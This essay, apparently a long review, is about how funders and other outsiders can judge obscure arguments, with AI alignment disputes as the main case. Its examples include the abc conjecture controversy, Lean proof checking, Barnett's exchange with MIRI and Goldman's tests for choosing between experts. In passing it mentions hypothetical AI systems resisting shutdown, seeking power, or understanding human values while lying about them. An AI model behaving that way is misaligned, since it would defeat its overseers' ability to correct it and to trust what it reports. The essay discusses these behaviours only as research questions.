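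These rules therefore stop obfuscated arguments from winning, along with any honest prover whose only argument is unstable. How good this trade-off is depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which nobody knows. The protocol is also designed for training AI systems, and a grantmaker reviewing a proposal has no estimator to match against its author. The grantmaker can still use the idea of stability, though. Of two cases of the same length, the one whose conclusion holds under moderate changes to every number is stronger than the one that requires every number to be nearly exact.

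### The abc dispute

Mathematicians can check long arguments better than most people, but they too have a long-running dispute about missing context. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *c* is smaller than *d*, but for 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is only 6. According to the conjecture, for every ε > 0 only finitely many such triples have *c* > *d*^(1+ε).

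Mochizuki's proof of the ABC conjecture used inter-universal Teichmüller theory, an enormous theory of his own that hardly anyone else understood. Three months later, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that he had therefore not yet proved anything. She wrote that he was responsible for convincing other mathematicians, and that they were not responsible for trying to understand him, although it would be nice of them to try.

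Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix did try to check the proof. They went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss it with Mochizuki, then reported that it breaks down at one step, Corollary 3.12 of his third paper. He replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal published by his own institute printed the proof in 2021. By then most mathematicians had stopped following the matter, according to the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*.

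Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. Mochizuki's proof has to compare many versions of a certain structure, and Joshi argues that Mochizuki never adequately showed that more than one version exists. Joshi thinks Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that there cannot be more than one.

The most thorough outside check so far comes from Project LANA, a team at ZEN University in Japan that is trying to turn the theory into code a computer can verify. ZEN University's *“Project LANA” Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes the team's position in July 2026, almost two years after the project began in full. Many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They suspended judgement because they could not tell whether the proof has a gap or they had not understood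 it deeply enough.

Woit took the report as confirmation that Scholze and Stix had been right. In *Various and Sundry* (2026) he wrote that there is a gap exactly where they had said, and that nobody has an argument to fill it except that the step is obvious. One of his readers, Wolfgang Keller, replied with passages from the report. LANA does not think the inconsistency Scholze and Stix described is enough by itself to defeat Mochizuki's strategy. It thinks the proof depends on a different condition, which is not plainly false but which it cannot prove. Scholze and Stix may therefore have located the gap correctly but given the wrong reason for it.

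Fourteen years after the announcement, the dispute is still open. The reply "you have misunderstood" has been used even against critics as able as Scholze, a Fields medalist, much as "you lack the context" is used in alignment. But the mathematicians have at least narrowed the disagreement to a single step, and they agree on what would settle it. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents computer code as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it, and includes skeleton code for the disputed step.

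### Proofs that a computer has checked

The code is written in Lean, a program for stating theorems and checking proofs. Its core, the kernel, checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Humans used to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

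On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day, before anyone could have understood it.

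They could do so because checking a Lean proof means answering only four questions, which Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement rather than another? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers them in a page. The statement was already in Lean's standard library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the library's statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

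The kernel checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to sample the steps and the proof's length hardly matters. On the same day, another mathematician released a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by a human in the ordinary way. Torres reports that readers using AI models had pointed out problems in it within hours. Mathematicians can rely on the kernel-checked proof, even though it would fill over 250 times as many pages as Masullo's.

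People still have to check the statement, which can be hard. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but state something false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Some statements are also long. To be sure that one recent proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, someone would have to read around 5,600 lines of definitions.

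Lean also prevents an author from defending a failed step by appealing to missing context. If the code for a step fails to compile because background is missing, the author has to write that background into the code, where everyone can see it.

### What Lean cannot do for alignment

Most alignment arguments get stuck at the first of Buzzard's questions. To prove in Lean that capable AI systems will resist being switched off, someone would have to define "capable", "AI system" and "resist" exactly. The proof might then succeed, but the original disagreement would become one about whether the systems that companies train fit those definitions, which no kernel can check.

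Researchers have proved theorems about power-seeking, and critics have mostly disputed the theorems' connection to real agents rather than the proofs. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges for such theorems and applies them to two models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and the other by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The coherence theorems behind the money pump have drawn the same kind of criticism. Machine-checking their proofs would not have answered Ngo, whose doubts were about trained systems, not the mathematics.

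The deductive part of Carlsmith's argument is one multiplication. Soares and Thorstad could both check it in Lean and their estimates would still differ by a factor of several million, because they disagree about the inputs.

Formal checking can do more when a safety claim is itself mathematical. Lean could confirm that the guarantee for prover-estimator debate follows from its assumptions, however long the proof. But someone would have to test by experiment whether human judgements of the smallest pieces are reliable.

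## How an appeal to missing context can protect weak reasoning

Unless a proof checker verifies the argument, someone defending a broken step can always reply that the critic has not understood the argument. This reply can protect weak reasoning in several ways, all of which are possible even when everyone involved is honest.

### The incomprehensibility bluff

The crudest way to protect a bad argument is to make it impossible to follow. *The Incomprehensibility Bluff* (2020), a LessWrong post, describes a listener who cannot understand a speaker. The speaker may know far more than the listener or be talking nonsense. Listeners who can't tell which judge the speaker by social cues such as qualifications, confidence and quick answers, so a speaker who displays them can gain by being deliberately unintelligible.

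Presenting nonsense as an argument that needs more context is an easy bluff, because nonsense takes less work to produce than sense. The bluff is also hard to attack. Critics of an obscure theory have to guess what it claims, so many of their objections miss what its author meant, and the author can truthfully say so. Listeners also dislike admitting that they are lost. If they all keep quiet for that reason, each assumes the others have understood.

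People can also bluff themselves, though one commenter thought "bluff" was the wrong word for this. Someone who can't quite follow his own theory may conclude that it is nonsense or that he is more insightful than even he can grasp, and the second conclusion is more flattering. An evaluator who checks only whether the speaker is sincere will miss these cases.

The post lists five tells. Each can also have an innocent cause:

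| Tell | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Special vocabulary where ordinary words would do | The terms mark distinctions that ordinary words blur |
| Unwillingness to explain or simplify | Two doctors arguing about an operation have no time for a layperson |
| Attacking people who ask questions | The speaker has answered the same question many times and is tired of it |
| No independent sign that the speaker knows the subject | The speaker is new, or works outside the usual institutions |
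| Great confidence in a field where little is certain | The speaker has unusually good evidence |

Several commenters thought the post overstated how common bluffing is and overlooked inferential distance and poor exposition. One of them, who often explains technical work to non-technical colleagues, thought bluffers were a small minority of the people who fail to make themselves understood. Another said that experts who hear an incomprehensible talk will just think the speaker is presenting badly, so a bluffer would want few experts in the audience.

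Another commenter suggested asking what kind of claim the speaker is making. If it is a theorem, the speaker should be able to give a simple example of the objects it concerns. If it is a physical theory, they should be able to give a prediction, and if it is a moral position, a dilemma it resolves. These requests resemble the test for vagueness, and they are more useful than the tells because a sincere but clumsy explainer can usually meet them.

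### Readers who credit what they cannot follow

The bluff depends on people giving credit for what they cannot understand. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber observed that readers all too often judge profound what they have failed to grasp, and he tried to explain why. His explanation starts from our normal assumption that someone who addresses us has something to say that is worth our effort. When a writer we trust is hard to read, we expect a larger reward and keep looking for an interpretation good enough to justify the work. If a sentence could mean several impressive things, almost every reader who looks will find one of them.

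Sperber thought the effect could reinforce itself in a group. Readers who can't judge a work for themselves treat other people's admiration as evidence that it is good, and their own admiration then becomes evidence for the next reader. A hundred admirers may therefore represent only a handful of independent judgements. The writer need not have intended this, and may be just as swayed by the admiration.

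Experiments suggest that obscurity impresses only some readers. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson added a sentence with an irrelevant equation to the abstracts of research papers. Readers with higher degrees in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate an abstract more highly with the equation, while readers trained in mathematics, science or technology did not. By contrast, Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that replacing ordinary words in application essays with longer ones made readers think the writers less intelligent. Perhaps this is because anyone can recognize a needlessly long word, while recognizing an unnecessary equation takes some mathematics. An evaluator who lacks the prerequisites for an alignment argument is more like the readers impressed by the equation.

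### Objections that count as misunderstandings

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman studied belief systems that resist all criticism in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011). An immunizing strategy is an argument that someone brings in from outside a belief system to protect it from evidence or criticism. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the system. Psychoanalysis is the standard example. Freud thought that patients resist interpretations that come too close to the truth, and he explained hostility to his theory the same way, so an objection to the theory could count as support for it.

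The appeal to missing context is usually an immunizing strategy, since nothing in the thesis of instrumental convergence implies that its critics will misunderstand it. But it becomes more like a defence mechanism in a community that teaches the idea of inferential distance along with its conclusions, because members then have a theory that predicts outsiders will find those conclusions absurd. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay decided that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, inferential distance is a much more likely cause than a real flaw. That rule is good for judging a chemist talking about chemistry, because we have other reasons to think that chemists know their subject. But if we applied it to anyone who claims special knowledge, it would make every outsider's objection worthless.

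Such a defence can arise without anyone designing it. Beliefs that come with a ready answer to criticism tend to last longer, whether or not they are true. Boudry and Braeckman offered their analysis as part of an explanation of why some belief systems are so persistent.

An appeal to missing context completely protects weak reasoning only when its defender treats every objection as a misunderstanding. A defender of instrumental convergence can avoid this by naming an objection that he would not dismiss that way. For instance, he might admit that Thorstad understands the thesis and would be right if capable agents turned out not to seek power even when it was useful to them.

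### The courtier's reply

People often make the appeal by telling a critic to read more. In December 2006 the biologist PZ Myers named this response the courtier's reply. Reviewers had complained that Richard Dawkins attacked religion in *The God Delusion* without having read enough theology. Myers wrote a parody in which a courtier defends the naked emperor of Andersen's tale by complaining that his critic has not studied the learned works on the leather of the emperor's boots. Those works all assume that the emperor is wearing boots, so they can't answer a critic who says he is naked.

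Defenders of theology replied that Dawkins had misread it and was attacking a God that few theologians believe in. Whoever was right about Dawkins, critics do sometimes attack a claim that nobody has made, and they can use Myers's label to avoid checking whether they have done so. Someone who thinks instrumental convergence means that computers want to live could protect a weak objection by calling any correction a courtier's reply.

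Telling a critic to read more is fair if they lack a prerequisite, but not if they reject a premise assumed throughout the reading list. If the list includes an argument for that premise, the defender should be able to cite the chapter. That is more helpful than naming an entire book, as the commenter under Hubinger's essay did.

### Who finishes the reading list

Even a fair reading list affects who finishes it. Suppose 1,000 people start a long list, 300 of them inclined to agree with it and 700 not. Half of the first group finish, but only 5% of the second do. That leaves 150 people who agree and 35 who don't, so 81% of those who finish agree, compared with 30% of those who started. The list's defenders can then truthfully report that most people who have read everything on it agree with them, even though the reading changed no one's mind.

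Something like this may happen in philosophy. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Their studies may have persuaded them, but believers are probably also more inclined to choose the subject. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the percentages alone.

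A single person can have the same effect on a group. One LessWrong commenter described people who unintentionally give listeners more considerations than they can keep in mind. Most listeners leave, including those who might have criticised the speaker, and the few who stay tend to defer. Newcomers then find a group that agrees deferring to the speaker makes sense.

People who find an argument convincing are more likely to finish reading it, so agreement among those who finish is weak evidence that the argument is right. Disagreement from people who finish is more informative, provided they did not read in order to write a rebuttal. Collier, who knew Yudkowsky's older writings well and still disagreed, is an example.

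### What the appeal is worth as evidence

An appeal to missing context should move an evaluator only a little when it also accompanies many weak proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the hard-to-follow proposals a funder receives are sound, and that the appeal comes with 80% of the sound proposals and 60% of the weak ones. Out of 100 proposals, the funder hears it for 16 of the 20 sound ones and 48 of the 80 weak ones. Since 16 of those 64 proposals are sound, hearing the appeal raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 20% to 25%.

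Hearing the appeal therefore raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 20% to 25%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or 4/3, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 1 to 3. If authors made the appeal for 90% of weak proposals, hearing it would instead lower the chance to about 18%. Nobody knows the true rates, so a funder can't be sure whether the appeal should raise or lower their estimate.

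The appeal does more damage when it persuades the funder to ignore other evidence. Suppose outside reviewers raise a serious objection to a quarter of sound proposals and three quarters of weak ones, whether or not the author makes the appeal. Among the 64 proposals, they will object to 4 of the 16 sound ones and 36 of the 48 weak ones:

| | Sound | Weak | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers object | 4 | 36 | 10% |
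| Reviewers do not object | 12 | 12 | 50% |

A funder who listens to the reviewers can tell a 10% prospect from a 50% one. If she instead accepts that outsiders object only because they lack context, she has to give all 64 prospects the same 25% estimate.

She would be right to ignore the reviewers if they objected to sound proposals as often as to weak ones. She may be able to check whether they do by reading their reviews of older proposals whose results are now known.

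### Barnett and MIRI on specifying human values

In most disputes, an evaluator can't check whether the critic has misunderstood, because nobody wrote down what each side had claimed. One dispute from October 2023 left a long written record. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, should change the minds of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger.

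His argument depends on keeping three problems apart:

- **Understanding.** An AI has accurate beliefs about what people value.
- **Specification.** People have an explicit function they can consult, which rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would.
- **Motivation.** The AI acts on those values.

Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had regarded both specification and motivation as hard. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers when people asked it whether an outcome was good, and it generally did what they meant rather than what they literally said. He thought this brought specification within reach, so MIRI should consider alignment easier than before. He said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or accusing MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand them. An AI could understand human values without solving the specification problem, since it might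 lie about them or stay silent.

All three men replied in the comments, and each began by addressing the claim Barnett had said he was not making. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He added that anyone whose close reading showed otherwise had reached a contradiction and needed to "back up and start over". Soares sensed that Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments but could not quickly pinpoint how. Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one to show that MIRI had never treated understanding human goals as an important part of the problem.

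Barnett replied to each of them that he had never said it did. He suspected that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" who stood for people with similar arguments. He sympathised because he had seen how often others misread Yudkowsky.

Bensinger called the cruder claim, that MIRI's case depended on AI being bad at language, a weirdly common misunderstanding, and he was probably right. Someone who has heard the same mistake from nineteen critics will reasonably expect it from the twentieth, even if that critic has read more carefully. An appeal to missing context can therefore protect an argument from its most careful critics, even when most critics do lack the context.

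Barnett had also explained himself badly. A year later, he agreed with a reader that his post was "important but not well executed" and blamed his own careless language. Even Linch, a reader whose summary Barnett largely endorsed, had needed another commenter's explanation to understand the point.

The discussion improved once people restated each other's views. After Barnett corrected him, Soares tried to put Barnett's argument in his own words. His first attempt repeated the claim Barnett had disowned, but Barnett accepted the second as close. Soares could then say where he disagreed. He thought that the ability to answer moral questions at a human level does not identify anything a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit.

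### The older texts

Barnett drew evidence from what MIRI's researchers had written before language models became capable. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be further from its centre. An explosion flings her out, which fulfils the wish. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to include all the judgements the wisher would make, a finite but not small amount of information.

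Barnett interpreted the problem as extracting those judgements. Yudkowsky replied that their complexity matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and getting even one simple thing into them reliably is hard. The essay is compatible with both readings. The wish-granting device understands no language and has no beliefs about what the wisher meant, so readers can't tell from the story whether its author was more worried about specification or motivation.

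MIRI has the better reading of a paper by Soares on value learning. Barnett quoted its warning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger pointed out that the passage is about engineers finding a person's preferences inside an AI's model of that person and connecting them to the AI's goals. The paper's abstract also warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as intended.

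A 2017 talk by Soares supports Barnett. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He then said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for the system to learn values and connecting the result correctly to the part that maximises. These are two separate tasks, and he did not say that only the connection was hard.

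Barnett's best evidence is an Arbital page from about 2017. Arbital was a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment concepts. The page's author, whom Barnett took to be Yudkowsky, wished for a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". Such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", but nobody had yet made a formal proposal that survived criticism. This passage seems to describe specification as both important and unsolved. But V "in all its glory" may mean what people would want after long and ideal reflection, and GPT-4's answers do not supply that. One commenter thought much of the dispute came from these two meanings of "human values".

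Changes in AI since then make the old texts harder to interpret. Barnett recalled that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected developers to give an AI a goal, often a formula written in code, which it would follow exactly. If AI worked that way, writing the right goal would be most of the work of giving it to the AI. With language models, these are separate tasks, because a model can describe what people value whether or not training has made those values its goals. Someone writing before language models had less reason to say which task was harder, so the two sides could disagree about the old texts without anyone misremembering.

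Wentworth relied on missing context more openly. He told Barnett that Barnett had basically not understood the argument, and that conveying it takes "a whole stack of mental models", none of them particularly legible. He thought most of the published arguments were attempts to squeeze those models into "leaky analogies". This was candid and may well be true, and Wentworth did write out a long explanation of his own. But if the published texts are only leaky analogies for a view that nobody has managed to write down, no quotation can count against that view. Wentworth also estimated that the three men would have endorsed his explanation as readily in 2016 as in 2023, which nobody can check. A later reviewer noted that if so many literate people misread the young Yudkowsky, as this kind of defence implies, he must have been a bad writer.

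The record settles some of the dispute. MIRI did not claim that advanced AI would fail to understand human values, and Barnett never said that it did. MIRI also counted specification among the hard problems. Bensinger recalled that in 2014 MIRI had adopted "value specification" as a name for whatever remains of the alignment problem once someone can reliably make an AI maximise diamonds. He said MIRI had considered this a "smallish but nontrivial part" of the problem, and he suspected that its use of the term had been needlessly confusing. It is less clear how small MIRI thought this part was, since the Arbital page seems to give it much more weight.

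The texts can't show whether GPT-4 was good news for alignment. Bensinger asked what anyone gains by asking an AI moral questions when they could already ask a person. Barnett answered that a function in a computer is easy to consult, so developers can use it to score an AI's behaviour during training. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Barnett's plan also needs a way to make the AI keep the intended goals in situations very different from its training, which sounded to him like basically the whole alignment problem. Barnett agreed that this part was unsolved, and thought MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than its old ones.

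## Judging the arguer without following the argument

A grantmaker who cannot follow either side of a dispute like Barnett's with MIRI may still be able to tell who is more likely to be right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice with no time to become an expert can choose between two experts who disagree.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. A statement is exoteric if the novice can tell. Most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the novice has to judge the expert instead, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for doing so:

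1. how each expert performs in argument with the other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what "meta-experts", people qualified to rate experts, think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

### Performance in argument

Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her rival produces, and the rival never manages to answer hers. A novice who can't assess the answers may still infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman thinks this inference is reasonable but inconclusive. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

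This test has a particular weakness in alignment because telling a critic that he lacks context counts as an answer. That reply fits any objection, so a novice counting unanswered objections will favor whoever always uses it. The novice would also have credited MIRI with three rebuttals of Barnett, although all three began with a claim he had not made. It helps to ask the critic after each reply whether it addressed what he meant. A stubborn critic will always say no, but he can be asked to explain how his claim differs from the one the reply addressed.

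### Counting experts

Counting the experts on each side works only if they have reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two people who both accept a claim, the likelihood ratio is the ratio for the first person multiplied by

P(second accepts it | first accepts it, and it is true) / P(second accepts it | first accepts it, and it is false).

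If a second person follows a guru blindly, he is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right. It also adds none if he agrees only 40% of the time, provided he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

Suppose a researcher accepts 60% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones, so her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 3. If an equally good colleague independently accepts the same claim, the combined ratio is 3 × 3, or 9. If the colleague instead copies her half the time and otherwise judges for himself, he will accept 80% of the true claims she accepts and 60% of the false ones. The combined ratio is then 3 × 0.8/0.6, or only 4.

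In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and that the formal proof makes an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose their leaders well. If people who are good at spotting mistakes tend to leave bad gurus, their staying with a particular guru is some evidence for him. A funder who relied on this evidence would want to know how many followers had left.

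Copying happens in alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, uses himself as an example in *The problem of graceful deference*, a post from November 2025. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and had an elaborate explanation of why it would help with alignment. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. Anyone who treated his choice of subject as independent support for Yudkowsky's judgement was counting the same judgement twice.

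Counting experts can also mislead in the other direction. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey had at best heard of instrumental convergence, so if a majority of such experts rejected the thesis, that would be little evidence about whether it holds up under scrutiny.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those authorities consider fundamental. In alignment, people disagree about what is fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is relevant because it shows that someone can work on present systems, but it doesn't show that they can predict the behaviour of much more capable ones. A place on an alignment training programme shows that established alignment researchers think well of someone, which gives no reassurance to a funder who doubts those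 researchers' judgement.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An unfavourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study is therefore unusual enough to deserve attention. Hubinger's essay is similar, since he works for a company that sells AI and wrote that alignment remains unsolved.

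But the inference is weaker for AI than for drugs. A reputation for caution may be good for an AI company, and an alignment researcher's job is more secure if the problem remains open. Most people who know the subject well earn their living either from building AI or from studying its risks, so their interests seldom clearly favour one side. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole research community is especially hard for a novice to detect. His example is a field that habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders in order to attract funding.

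### Yudkowsky's track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without being an expert, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can check it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can check it) at another. In Goldman's example, someone predicts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can check that today, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some method, even if the novice never learns what it is. Ngo wanted this kind of evidence when he asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions.

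In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had begun to say in public that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, were giving this estimate too much weight because it came from Yudkowsky. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

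He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, including two predictions that plainly failed. In an essay last updated in 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

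Another example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing a self-improving AI, without needing much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and AI progress has since required enormous amounts of both. Garfinkel thinks this fits Hanson's view better, but adds that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

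The other examples are less useful to a novice. Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky for treating his early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive, and for relying on coherence arguments, a family that includes the money pump. A novice would have to assess the arguments to decide whether these were mistakes, and was looking at the track record to avoid doing that.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the examples to make a point and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. A list of misses shows that someone can be badly wrong but not how often, since three misses could come from four forecasts or from forty. After a long discussion, he wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he should have either dropped or properly defended his main claim, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other people who have thought hard about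 the subject. He would also have added caveats to the coherence example or left it out. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The nanotechnology forecast seemed especially relevant to him because Yudkowsky was now saying something similar about AI.

### What a record should change

Ngo objected in the comments that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding those. Garfinkel answered that this makes Yudkowsky an innovative thinker but doesn't mean his probabilities are reliable. By 2022 few people in their community still doubted that AI risk deserved attention,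 and the community needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

Ngo thought that halving or doubling a probability would rarely change a grant decision. Rohin Shah, who had summarised the 2021 debate, replied that the differences can be far larger. Work to prevent an engineered pandemic from ending humanity is useful only if AI does not do so first. A 50% chance of AI catastrophe halves the value of that work, while a 99.99% chance, a figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, divides it by 10,000. Ngo responded that nobody should take one number from a worldview and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky also thinks that money can do little to reduce the danger from AI, so someone who adopted his whole view would not necessarily move the pandemic money to AI.

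Both points seem right, but they apply to different decisions. A funder choosing which unfamiliar ideas to have someone investigate should care a great deal about originality and very little about a few wild misses. When she divides a budget between AI and pandemics, she relies on a numerical estimate, so a history of overconfident estimates is a reason to discount it.

### The Olympiad forecasts

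Yudkowsky has also done better than a well-informed rival on at least one question. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve more smoothly, tried to find near-term events on which they disagreed. One was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six very difficult problems. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

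If we take Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, he gave this result twice the probability that Christiano did, a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, but both men thought the result unlikely, and one such question can't establish that either is a good forecaster.

It supports his claims about superintelligence even less, because it bears on them only through what it tells us about the pace of progress. Suppose a funder starts with even odds between Yudkowsky's picture of progress and Christiano's. Suppose also that she would put the chance of catastrophe at 60% on the first picture and 30% on the second, which gives 45% overall. After the Olympiad her odds are 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky's picture, and the chance of catastrophe becomes

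2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%.

The figures are invented, but the small change is typical. Someone who expected rapid progress and perfectly obedient machines would have predicted the Olympiad result as well as Yudkowsky did. To compare the two, we would need forecasts about what AI systems do when someone tries to correct them. Even a good record on that question would cover only systems that people can still correct. An astronomer can build a record by predicting dozens of eclipses before 2130, but nobody can build a record on superintelligence before the first one arrives.

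### Cognitive islands

If outsiders can't check any of a field's results, track records don't help a novice. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls such a field a cognitive island if it also has no connection to a field whose results outsiders can check. Only someone with expertise in a cognitive island can recognise its experts. Car repair is not an island, because anyone can see whether the car starts. Most of us can't judge the results of particle physics, but it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on those results and we can see that reactors work. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely islands.

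Outsiders can check some alignment work by its results. Christiano helped develop training from human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots follow instructions, and anyone who has used a chatbot can see that the training does something. But chatbots work whether or not a superintelligence would resist being switched off, so their success tells us little about that claim. Nguyen distinguishes cognitive islands, where outsiders have no test of expertise, from cognitive swamps, where tests exist but are hard for outsiders to use. He gives high-end finance before the mortgage crash as a possible example of a swamp. Alignment as a whole seems closer to a swamp, though its claims about superintelligence seem the hardest for outsiders to check.

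Nguyen thinks experts on an island can still be useful, because someone with partial expertise can recognise a better expert, for instance an adviser whose new arguments repeatedly turn out, on reflection, to be better than his own. This works only if his own judgement is fairly sound. If it is badly wrong, he will choose advisers who share his errors, become more confident when they agree with him, and choose his next advisers even less well. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen to honest, careful people.

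It also means that people who disagree about an island's subject can't settle the matter by consulting its experts, because they will pick different ones. This happened in a discussion under *The problem of graceful deference*. Benson-Tilsen had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI. One commenter preferred the computer scientist Stuart Russell and also nominated Amandeep Singh Gill, a United Nations envoy who has helped to negotiate international recommendations on AI. Another, who had never heard of Gill, read a quotation in which Gill hoped AI would speed up progress on the UN's development goals, and concluded that Gill badly misunderstood how much AI would change. Each commenter judged expertise by his own view of the subject, so a minister reading the exchange would learn whom each side trusts but would still have to choose between them.

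### Agreement without explanation

There is a mathematical argument that two people can agree without either explaining anything. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people's estimates of a probability must be equal under two conditions. They must have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before each learned something private. Each must also know the other's current estimate, know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

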